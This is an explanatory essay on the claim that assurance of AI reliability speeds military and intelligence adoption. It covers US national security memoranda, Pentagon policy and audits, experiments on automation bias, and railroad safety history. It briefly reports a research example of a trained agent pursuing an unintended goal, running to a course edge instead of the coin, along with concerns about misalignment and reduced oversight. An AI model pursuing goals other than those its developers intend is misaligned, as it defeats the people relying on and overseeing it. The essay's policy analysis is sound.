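# The argument that AI must be reliable before militaries and agencies can adopt it

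## What the argument claims and who makes it

The adoption argument is that investing in the reliability of artificial intelligence (AI) lets armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt it, and so helps them compete with rivals. American officials, defence analysts and campaigners on AI risk have made this argument since 2021, for different reasons. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden, made it to officers at the National Defense University in Washington on 24 October 2024, the day the White House released NSM-25, its national security memorandum on AI.

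Most of the speech was about speed. Sullivan warned that rivals could take the advantage by deploying AI faster, even if American companies built the better models. He then made a point he called a little counterintuitive, that work on security and trustworthiness would let agencies move faster. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said, and people who lack confidence in a system's safety and reliability are slower to experiment with it, adopt it and use it. He closed by asking the officers to adopt the technology "and to do it fast".

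Sullivan wanted the audience to see the new framework of risk-management commitments that came with NSM-25 as a source of speed, though officers usually find that safety rules slow them down, with a review to pass or a test to schedule. He supported his claim by comparing the commitments to safety standards on the early railroads, and gave no example of an AI system that doubt had held back. He also used "uncertainty" in two senses. Earlier in the speech it meant the open question of how far and how fast AI will advance, while in "uncertainty breeds caution" it means doubt about whether a given system will work as expected. Testing can settle much of the doubt about a given system, but it doesn't help an officer who holds off because next year's model may make this year's obsolete.

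### Four claims

Sullivan's few sentences run together several claims that can be true or false separately. Spelled out, the adoption argument has four.

1. Institutions do not field AI they doubt, and operators do not use it. Fielding means putting a system into operational service, as distinct from buying or testing it.
2. Assurance removes that doubt and saves more time than it takes. Assurance is the work of producing evidence, through testing, analysis and monitoring, that a system will behave as required.
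3. Wider and faster adoption gives a country an advantage over its rivals. Adoption means fielding together with actual, sustained use by the people the system is for.
4. The same spending lowers catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control, through accident, misuse or AI acting against human intentions.

Suppose that without proper testing, doubt would delay a system by D months, while assurance would take A months and leave enough doubt to delay it another R months. Claim 2 is true only if A + R is less than D. If a commander would have fielded the system untested after one month, three months of testing delays it, even if the testing is useful for other reasons. The claim also depends on the tests going well. Honest testing of a bad system gives people better reasons to doubt it, and the system stays out of service until engineers repair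 it, so A has to include the time for repairs.

Claims 1 to 3 are aimed at officials. A general can accept all three without holding any view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Claim 4 is the reason people who worry about catastrophe make the argument. They want money and talent to go into making AI dependable and controllable, and appealing to competition with China seems a better way to get them than warning about the end of the world. But claim 4 does not follow from the others. The benefit described in claims 1 to 3 is that more AI gets used, sooner. For someone worried about catastrophe, that may itself be a danger, because it can mean acceleration (faster development or deployment of more capable AI than would otherwise have happened) and because people who trust a system may take more risks with it (risk compensation).

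### What the words mean

"Reliable" and "safe" are vague words, and much of the argument's appeal comes from blurring their meanings. President Donald Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Section 6 defines four properties that an AI system should have. A hypothetical program that picks out trucks in drone footage shows how these properties differ.

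- Reliability is performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. The program finds enough of the trucks in the clear desert daylight for which its makers built it.
- Robustness is keeping up performance under varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. The program still finds trucks in snow, or under camouflage netting.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. The developers can get the program to look for trucks, and not for the tyre tracks that usually come with them.
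- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when needed. An analyst can see that the program has begun to mark tractors as trucks, and can put that right or switch it off.

Nguyen and Horowitz assessed the directive for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (2026). Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, described the last two properties in military terms, saying that a system should be steerable to the commander's intent and controllable when it drifts.

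Steerability comes closest to what AI researchers call alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A system can be reliable without being steerable. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and under those conditions the agent fully met the White House's definition of reliability. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge.

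None of the four definitions sets a threshold. "As required" leaves someone else to decide how many missed trucks are too many. A year earlier, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) made a broader complaint. It argued that AI technologists were replacing established safety methods and terms with ill-defined ones, which speeds military use of AI by lowering the standard it has to meet. The White House's four terms are clearer than that complaint would suggest, but almost any system can still meet them because they set no threshold.

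### From the 2021 commission to a "prerequisite"

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the President and Congress, gave the same warning in its final report in March 2021, three years before Sullivan spoke. In the chapter *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the commissioners wrote that if AI systems routinely fail to work as designed, or are unpredictable in ways that do serious harm, "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them," Congress will refuse to pay for them, and the public will withhold its support.

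These four refusals may need different remedies. An operator may stop using a tool after a bad week with it, whereas Congress is more likely to act after a public failure. A test report that satisfies a programme manager might not persuade the operator or Congress.

The phrase "justified confidence" came from an international engineering standard, which defines assurance as the grounds for such confidence and calls for stronger grounds the more people depend on a system. The word "justified" matters because, as the commissioners noted, people trust machines too much as well as too little, and Claim 1 covers only trusting them too little.

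The commission wanted AI adopted quickly. NSCAI's *The Final Report* set a 2025 deadline for laying the foundations for widespread use of AI across the Department of Defense. The introduction to NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) borrowed a rule from the basketball coach John Wooden, "be quick, but don't hurry". It argued that hurrying would be counterproductive if it made Americans lose confidence in AI, and that delay would leave the next generation to fight a modern adversary with old tools.

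Sullivan's claim is stronger than theirs. The commissioners' argument applies only if systems routinely fail. For Sullivan, a lack of confidence is enough, so a system that works may go unused because nobody has shown that it works. This version supports funding evidence as well as better engineering, but it is also harder to check. In 2023, the National Academies studied the testing of AI for the Department of the Air Force. They used the commission's language about justified confidence and described the department's adoption of AI so far as limited and slow. The argument predicts slow adoption, but thin budgets or old computer networks would cause it too.

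*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, bases the argument mainly on the risk of a public backlash. It calls effective risk management "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it", because an AI disaster could turn the public against the technology and set American AI back for years, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power. The remedies it proposes are also national in scale, and include a well-funded federal testing centre, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and rehearsed plans for responding to incidents. The claim about backlash may well be right, but it has little bearing on whether a squadron trusts its software. A speaker who moves between the two claims is using evidence for one to support the other.

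Four months later, *Off Target* returned to the question of fielding AI. Agencies limit what an AI system can see and do. For example, an analysis tool gets access to limited data, and a planning tool has no authority to carry out its plans. As systems become more capable, agencies lose more by each restriction, because a planner that could act would be worth much more than one that can only suggest. At that point, the paper predicts, "the binding constraint will become trust". CNAS concedes that the main limit on AI in national security so far has been that the systems were not good enough, and that alignment has mattered less. On that reading, claim 1 is largely a forecast, at least where it concerns doubts about alignment.

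### Why adoption counts as an advantage

Claim 3 rests mostly on history, particularly that of armed forces that had an invention but gained little from it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later ran the Pentagon's office for policy on emerging capabilities, set out his "adoption-capacity theory" in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) and applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The theory explains how quickly a military innovation spreads, and who gains from it, by how much money and organisational upheaval it requires. The money required depends on the price of each unit and on whether commercial demand helps to pay for development. The upheaval is greatest when an innovation disrupts what a force regards as its central task or threatens the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

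His favourite case is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but because it was the best in the world at using battleships, it valued the carrier mainly for launching planes that could spot for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship, and they changed naval warfare by using the carrier as a mobile airfield. Understanding what carriers were for was not enough, however. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier operations and failed.

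Horowitz writes that whether a technology works in predictable and explainable ways influences whether senior leaders trust it and use it. But reliability is only one of several factors he lists, and his most vivid examples illustrate others. The Royal Navy's problem was its attachment to the battleship, which better test results would not have changed. He blames bureaucratic politics for the American military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The history therefore supports the view that adoption matters a great deal, but gives much weaker support to the view that doubt about reliability is what holds it back.

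Researchers disagree about how long an early adopter's advantage lasts. Horowitz thought that if military AI stayed close to commercial AI, it would spread quickly and the gains from going first would shrink. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) instead treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, finds uses nearly everywhere and delivers its full benefits only when the technologies around it change as well. They compare it to electricity. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved little energy, and the large gains came after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Armed forces also took decades to adopt electricity piecemeal, and those with a strong civilian electrical industry behind them did best. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but still could not keep up with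 Britain. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

This both supports and weakens the adoption argument. If Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe are right, late adopters do not simply catch up, so being good at adoption is very valuable. But they describe a broad, slow process that depends more on engineers and industry than on any single decision to field a system. Saving a few months on one system makes little difference to that process unless the saving is repeated across hundreds of systems. Sullivan was thinking about much shorter periods. He told the officers that an AI application might look fundamentally different in six weeks. An agency that takes a year to approve a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, will be using something its rivals have already replaced. These historical cases cannot show whether AI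 will follow electricity's timetable or a much faster one.

### Who is speaking

Officials who make the argument want AI fielded, and this holds across two administrations with little else in common. Trump's White House blamed slow adoption on its predecessors' bureaucracy, a competing explanation to Sullivan's, but it still included assurance alongside adoption among the four pillars of its policy. Horowitz saw more continuity than change between the two memoranda, and Nguyen described the new one as requiring both speed and safeguards. The meaning of trust has also widened. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises that troops can rely on AI when it matters most, and part of that promise is that no company will be able to switch a system off without approval, which concerns trust in the supplier rather than the software.

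Defence analysts want military AI to work. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), Josh Wallin's report on how the Pentagon tests AI, notes that testers and operators may resist a system that has learned novel tactics, even if those tactics improve its performance, because they cannot follow its reasons. Wallin advises attending to explainability early. Sullivan's speech presented competition as a reason to pay for assurance. Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, by then retired and working as a consultant, saw competition as a threat to it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he said at the report's launch that he feared the race with China would squeeze testing, and that the military would then discover on the battlefield that its systems did not work as intended.

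A third group makes the argument to avert catastrophe. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) two months before Sullivan's speech. The group compared a misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on its launch pad, called AI safety "a required element of geopolitical power", and argued on that basis for a law requiring outside evaluation of the most advanced models. AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, goes further and argues that the alignment tax (the performance, time or money developers give up to make a system aligned) can be negative.

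The groups overlap. Janet Egan and her two co-authors work with CNAS, a defence think tank, but they also worry about loss of control over AI, and Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, funded them. CNAS states that it keeps sole editorial control of its work. The groups are easier to tell apart by what each would do if claim 2 were false and assurance slowed fielding on balance. An official whose aim is fielding would have a reason to cut assurance. An analyst would probably keep it wherever failure kills people on one's own side, as it did in 2003, when Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three people. An advocate trying to prevent a catastrophe might be relieved that a dangerous system was being fielded more slowly.

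The Center for AI Policy wants a law, which fits this picture because an agency that really believed claims 1 to 3 would demand the evaluations without one. However, *Off Target* suggests a reason an agency's demand might not be enough. AI developers would benefit from better alignment, but they are competing for market share now, and it is hard for any of them to move scarce staff and computing power from that competition to a problem that may arrive later.

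## How doubt about reliability keeps AI out of use

Several people have to agree before an AI system enters service and stays there, and they worry about different things. Looking at each person's decision separately helps to check claim 1, that institutions do not field AI they doubt and operators do not use it.

### Who can stop a system

Before software runs on an American government network, a senior official has to grant it authority to operate, which means formally accepting the risk. The official asks mainly about security, such as who could break in, what could leak, and how soon the vendor will fix known flaws. The official can judge these from a trial attack on the system and a repair plan, but not from proof that a program finds 99% of the trucks. Certifying a weapon or an aircraft is closer to what Sullivan had in mind, because the doubt there is about performance. Realistic trials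 can settle that doubt, especially if the testers do not work for the developer.

Such testers seem to be scarce. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They found agreement that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI. The respondents also preferred caution to speed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey, and the sample is too small to represent the whole profession.

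A commander answers personally for what a system does. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Paul Lushenko (2026), who teaches at the US Army War College, notes that leaders who lose a war on a machine's advice could face anything from censure to removal from command. Trials under the conditions of the commander's own mission would help, as would a clear account of where the system fails and how to stop it. But a commander's worry about blame can also be eased without any evidence about the system. Among the officers Lushenko surveyed, those who favoured requiring Congress to approve military AI trusted it somewhat more, though the result was only weakly significant. Such approval may, he suggests, shield commanders from blame, but it would not make the system less likely to fail.

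An AI system can fall out of use because operators ignore it without telling anyone. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has mapped the ways it fails, and then bypass it. At that point, certification from Washington probably does little to restore their trust. Practice using the tool and catching its mistakes would do more. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, treats acquiring AI and building servicemembers' trust in it as separate problems. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, goes further and argues that the military should stop aiming for a reliable model and instead aim for one that fits the people who work with it.

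Congress can refuse to fund a system, and legislators are likely to want evidence that units use it and that it is worth its price, which a low error rate does not establish. Allies may refuse to share a system, because a government that strikes a target based on a recommendation from American software will have to defend the strike at home. Sullivan told the officers that the United States could not lead the world in AI if people did not trust its systems. To resolve its doubts, an ally would need access to the test results or trials under its own rules of engagement, but secrecy could prevent both, however good the results were.

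### When test results change the decision

A small model helps to show when evidence of reliability gets a system into service. An official gains B if a fielded system works and loses L if it fails. The official believes that it will fail with probability p. Fielding it is then worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, and leaving it out is worth nothing, so the official fields it when

p < B / (B + L).

If B is 1 and L is 99, the threshold is 1%. Suppose the official thinks a system's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. The average is 2.55%, which is above the threshold, so the official doesn't use the system. This is the situation Sullivan described.

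Now testers run 300 trials, and the system passes them all. A system with a 5% failure rate would pass all 300 about once in five million attempts, while one with a 0.1% rate would do so about three times in four. The official becomes almost certain that the rate is 0.1%, and the system goes into service. Thirty clean trials would have been enough, because the official was considering only two possible rates. An official who began with no view about the failure rate would need about 300 clean trials to be 95% confident that it was below 1%.

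If the true failure rate had been 5%, the same trials would have produced about 15 failures, and the system would have stayed out of use. Assurance therefore speeds up adoption only for systems that turn out to be reliable enough to use.

The trials must also resemble actual use. The coin-seeking agent in CNAS's example would have passed 300 trials if the coin had always been at the right-hand end. The results also apply only to the version tested. Kane and Chaudhry point out that generative models do many tasks and change constantly, so testing a system once and then deploying it forever is obsolete.

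So far, leaving the system out has cost nothing. If the official thinks that a rival will gain from every month of waiting, leaving it out has a cost too. Call that cost D (an amount of loss here, where earlier it was a number of months). The official now fields the system when

p < (B + D) / (B + L).

With D at 2, the threshold rises to 3%. The official still believes that the failure rate averages 2.55%, so he or she now fields the same system without testing it. A leader who fears delay can therefore reject the adoption argument without disputing any of the facts about reliability. The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026, which required adopting frontier models within 30 days of release, implies a high D. Horowitz (2026) sees a similar danger with nuclear weapons. He thinks that the less confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the more likely it is to integrate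 AI in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed.

Lowering the commander's loss, L, has the same effect as raising the harm from delay, D. If political cover reduces L from 99 to 30, the threshold is about 3.2% even if delay does no harm, and the commander again deploys the untested system.

Testing is still valuable to leaders who fear delay. With D at 2, fielding the untested system is worth −1.55 on average. If tests were instant and free, testing first would be worth −0.55, because the official would field the good system and leave out the bad one. The tests are therefore worth 1 unit, compared with 0.45 when delay does no harm. Leaders in a hurry have more reason than patient ones to fund tests, provided the results come quickly. If the harm from waiting exceeds 1 unit, they do better to skip the tests. The adoption argument is strongest as a case for faster testing. A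 plea for more testing at the present speed may fail to persuade the leaders it is meant to win over.

### Too little trust and too much

The official in the model revises p correctly as evidence comes in, but people who work with machines often do not. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), an influential review, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished two errors. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, often because it has given too many false alarms. Misuse is relying on automation so much that people stop monitoring it properly. In a later review, *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for trust that matches what a system can do, rather than simply try to increase trust.

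Later researchers call the tendency to rely too much on machines automation bias, and the tendency to reject a machine's good advice algorithm aversion. Both have led to deaths. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of algorithm aversion from 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. The Patriot accidents of 2003 involved automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to faults in the missile system's automated tracking and identification of aircraft, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

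Claim 1 covers only disuse, but misuse is at least as serious, because officials often approve a system on the grounds that a human will check it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Suppose a program errs in 2% of cases and its operator catches half the errors, so that errors get through in 1% of cases. If engineers then cut the program's error rate to 1.5%, but the operator relaxes and catches only a tenth of the errors, uncaught errors rise to 1.35% of cases.

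The mechanism is real, although the numbers are invented. In a review of the research that Kahn and colleagues cite, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more such errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly very high than with one whose accuracy varied. Evidence that removes an operator's doubt can therefore also remove the vigilance that the approval depended on.

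### What experiments with users have found

In the largest experiment on the subject, Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm after answering, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

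People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Some knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it, but extensive knowledge seems to make them less willing. These figures include every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure reliance on the AI but don't show who relied on it wisely.

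In a result that bears directly on claim 2, describing the AI as extensively tested made people more likely to take its advice, but by less than two percentage points. If that held for soldiers, a good test record would do little to change how operators behave.

That finding may not hold for soldiers. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy, West Point, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. The comparison group's figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. A single sentence about testing nearly doubled how often the cadets deferred, which is the most encouraging result for the adoption argument from any experiment with future users. But the researchers set at random whether the advice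 was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, and a false claim would presumably have worked as well.

The cadets also followed bad advice less often. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, where a careful look would show the mistake, an estimated 8.3% of cadets' answers followed it, compared with 18.2% in the other group, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The researchers tentatively attributed this to military education. Horowitz was cautious about extending the result, telling Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The difference may also reflect timing, since the comparison group took the test in 2022, mostly or wholly before chatbots became familiar.

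The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44 or 45% of the easier rounds, but that figure is doubtful. The researchers describe counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets, each with five easier rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, would have received AI advice about 524 times, and the study counts 516 rounds. The count therefore seems to include many rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who then had no reason to change the answer. If so, the figure doesn't show how often soldiers reject a machine's good advice, and the experimental evidence for widespread disuse is weaker than it looks.

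Senior officers will decide what to field, and Lushenko surveyed some of them at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He asked each to imagine a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI technology, and he randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its precision, its autonomy, the civilian deaths it caused and who regulated it. The officers then rated their trust in it, which he converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports nearly 100 usable responses, from officers who happened to be available and do not represent the armed forces.

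Average trust was 0.70 at the highest level of precision and 0.59 at the lowest. Autonomy mattered about as much, with trust at 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine acted alone. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 at the highest level of deaths. International regulation raised trust compared with no regulation. The officers wanted an accurate system, but they were at least as concerned about what it would be used for and who would oversee it, and better engineering cannot settle those questions.

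Whether China, Russia or an ally had adopted the technology made no significant difference to participants' trust. Competition can make delay riskier and so push a system into service without easing the doubts of the people who must use it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, had already warned that officers may approve technologies they do not trust. That weakens the first half of claim 1, since doubt does not always prevent fielding. It is still unclear whether operators will keep using what their superiors have approved. Surveys and aircraft-spotting games cannot settle that, because nobody in them works with the same tool for months or suffers the consequences of its mistakes.

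### Sullivan's railroads

Sullivan's one historical example was the early railroads, where he said safety standards let trains run faster "thanks to increased certainty, confidence, and compatibility". The claim is sound as physics, because a train can safely go only as fast as its brakes allow. Brakemen on freight trains used to stand on top of the moving cars and work the hand brakes one by one. In British trials in the 1870s, trains running at about 47 miles an hour took about 1,120 yards to stop with hand brakes alone. Good continuous brakes, which the driver applied to every car at once, could stop a train in about 250 yards. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a train with the better brakes could go about twice as fast and still stop in the same distance.

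But the brakes came before the standards. George Westinghouse adapted his air brake to long freight trains in about 1887, around the time Ely Janney developed an automatic coupler for joining cars. The economic historian Aldrich writes in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that railroads began to install both after 1888 because they raised productivity as well as safety. By 1891, 75 to 80% of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes, according to historical notes published by Stanford University.

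Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act two years later. It required automatic couplers on every car, and enough power brakes on every train for the driver to control it without brakemen. Regulators extended the deadline to August 1900. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), a history published by the railroads' federal regulator, records that the companies had generally opposed safety laws in the 1880s because of the cost and the expected harm to efficiency, so they evidently did not believe that rules would speed them up. Air brakes spread much more slowly on freight trains than on passenger trains, but the law still mattered. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, lists federal regulation among the influences on their spread, along with technical problems and the organisation of the brakemen.

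Sullivan's comparison is strongest on "compatibility." Freight cars passed between companies' tracks, but many had couplers that did not match, and state safety laws conflicted. The 1893 Act provided for a standard height for the bars that joined freight cars. No company could have standardized the height alone, however much it trusted its own equipment.

Doubt also slowed adoption of the air brake, though not quite in the way Sullivan argues. Railroad mechanics at first dismissed the brake as a delicate toy, and Massachusetts railroads took it seriously only after a fatal collision at Revere in 1871. In Britain, a royal commission compared eight kinds of brake in about 70 runs, and Westinghouse's automatic brake clearly won. Yet adoption stalled for reasons other than a lack of evidence. In 1877 the government complained that the companies had not even begun to agree on what a good brake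 required. Each was fitting the brake in which its own officers had an interest.

Brakes and couplers did make the work they were designed for safer. The table gives Aldrich's death rates for American trainmen, with the rate for the last cause calculated by subtraction.

| Trainmen killed per thousand | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling cars | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Falls from cars and blows from overhead obstructions | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
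| Other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| All causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

Deaths from coupling fell by more than half, but by 1901 a rise in deaths from other causes had cancelled much of the gain. Some of those other deaths came from collisions. The main protection against collisions was block signals, which divide a line into sections and admit only one train to each at a time. The 1893 Act did not require them, and Aldrich blames many collisions on the small number of signals on American lines. In 1901, British trainmen, whose railways used signals more and carried less freight, died at less than a third of the American rate.

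Total deaths on American railroads rose steeply. A table reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's blog, gives 2,541 for 1880. *Railway Accidents* gives 9,840 for the year to June 1903, and Webb, in *The Economics Of Railroad Construction*, gives 10,046 for the following year. Aldrich (2010), in *Death Rode the Rails*, puts the 1907 toll at nearly 12,000. Better reporting probably explains part of the increase, and growth in traffic much of the rest. Better couplers could not have saved the trespassers, who made up about half the people killed in the year to June 1904.

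The comparison also has a more basic problem, because these figures suggest that doubt about safety did not keep the railroads out of use. McDonald writes that pictures of wrecks frightened many Americans into refusing to travel by train. But the railroads carried 269 million passengers in 1880, when most freight trains still relied on hand brakes, and kept growing while the death toll rose. People used trains because they were useful, and either accepted the danger or let the brakemen bear it.

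Better brakes did not settle how fast a train should go. On 12 June 1913, at Stamford, Connecticut, an express ran past a stop signal in daylight on straight track. The driver braked too late and hit the train ahead. The Westinghouse Legacy's *Brakes and Collisions* describes the letter that George Westinghouse, who invented the air brake, then sent to the New York Times to call for national standards and speed limits.

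## Whether the Pentagon waits for assurance before fielding AI

The Pentagon adopted claim 1 as policy in 2022, in its *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*. "Responsible AI" is the department's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, summarises the reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026. Responsible AI would build trust, which would overcome uncertainty and hesitancy and so speed up adoption. Sullivan told the officers much the same two years after the strategy came out.

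The department divided the work into 64 lines of effort, such as building tools and procedures to apply its ethical principles at each stage of a system's life. Sean Courtney, a Navy lieutenant who studies how the services buy AI, points out that the department explicitly rejected a last-minute check before fielding. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026) quotes the Pathway's description of Responsible AI as a "force multiplier".

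The Pentagon fielded AI office software and AI tools that advise commanders before much of this work was done, and its people used them. Claim 1 is therefore not true without qualification, though it fits weapons better.

### What the auditors found

GAO's auditors worked on the report from September 2024 to October 2026. They reviewed the department's guidance, spoke to officials and surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the armed services, about one AI use each. The uses ranged from automatic target recognition to agentic AI, software that carries out tasks with little supervision.

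The office responsible for this work was understaffed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's account of the report, a 2023 memo authorised ten positions in the Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the division had filled three, a figure that Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) also reports. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In February they also counted 378 AI uses across the department, or 126 for each filled position. The Pathway leaves the assessment of each system to the services and agencies, but the division is supposed to give them guidance and tools.

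The council through which the services and agencies coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing tasks, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO they had run into problems during those months that collaboration could have eased. In April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway was released, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were still incomplete.

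EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that four of the ten survey respondents said no requirement for their system matched the Pentagon's Responsible AI principles. Four had not identified any operational risks. Seven expected continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any. The Air Force respondent complained that the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models were opaque, and a Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified networks, according to Bot Mutiny.

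Ten cases cannot represent 378, and officials believe the true total is higher. The survey also ran from June to August 2025, before the Pentagon's current strategy, and some of the systems may not yet have been in service. GAO checked whether the department had done the work it promised, but did not test whether that work sped up adoption. Its auditors repeat the Pathway's premise as a reason for doing the work. The department might have adopted AI faster with a full staff and a finished plan, but it evidently did not require either before going ahead.

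### The strategy of January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made speed the explicit priority in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He told his AI office to get the latest models into use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

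Hegseth said openly that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define alignment or estimate either risk. In the terms of the earlier model, he was asserting that delay is very harmful.

The memorandum is less clear about testing than most accounts suggest. Hegseth called for eliminating "blockers to" a list that includes data sharing, authority to operate, and test and evaluation. Read literally, this could mean removing whatever obstructs testing, which anyone who makes the adoption argument would welcome. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", so testing seems to be one of the policies that Hegseth thought were in the way. His speech at SpaceX's Texas headquarters that month has the same ambiguity. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*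 that Hegseth promised a wartime approach to people and policies that block progress, and said "we are blowing up these barriers" about barriers in areas including testing.

Congress requires some testing of major weapons by law, and the board cannot waive that. Most AI software is not a major weapon, however, and the Pentagon itself wrote both the Pathway and the 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems, so the board could presumably waive requirements in both. Hegseth also ordered his AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with his memorandum.

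He told the office to measure how quickly it deploys systems, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on use and mission impact. Measuring use makes sense if the worry is that good tools sit idle, but a tool that people trust too much scores as well on use as one that deserves their trust. The mission figures will show the difference only if someone traces bad outcomes back to the tool.

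An order to move in 30 days doesn't give the services the means to do so. Courtney found that all three services he studied routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. In the Army, approval for an office network does not cover a unit in the field, so each setting needs its own assessment. Courtney sees the Barrier Removal Board as a way to deal with obstacles one at a time after they appear.

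Some of the delay comes from repeating assurance that another service has already done. Courtney imagines an AI system that the Air Force has certified to predict faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would start again and would not even have to read the Air Force's evidence, because the services have no common standard for what counts as enough evidence. A shared standard would let one set of tests shorten several approvals. This is one of the better arguments for claim 2, that assurance saves more time than it takes, although Courtney offers it as a proposal and reports no measured savings.

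### The cuts to the test office

Hegseth had already reduced independent testing. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work under realistic conditions before troops receive them. The services run most of the tests, and the office approves their plans and judges the results. In May 2025, Hegseth argued in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that redundant functions in the office were slowing the delivery of the best systems. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that he cut the office's authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30, ended its contractor support within seven days and projected savings of $300 million a year.

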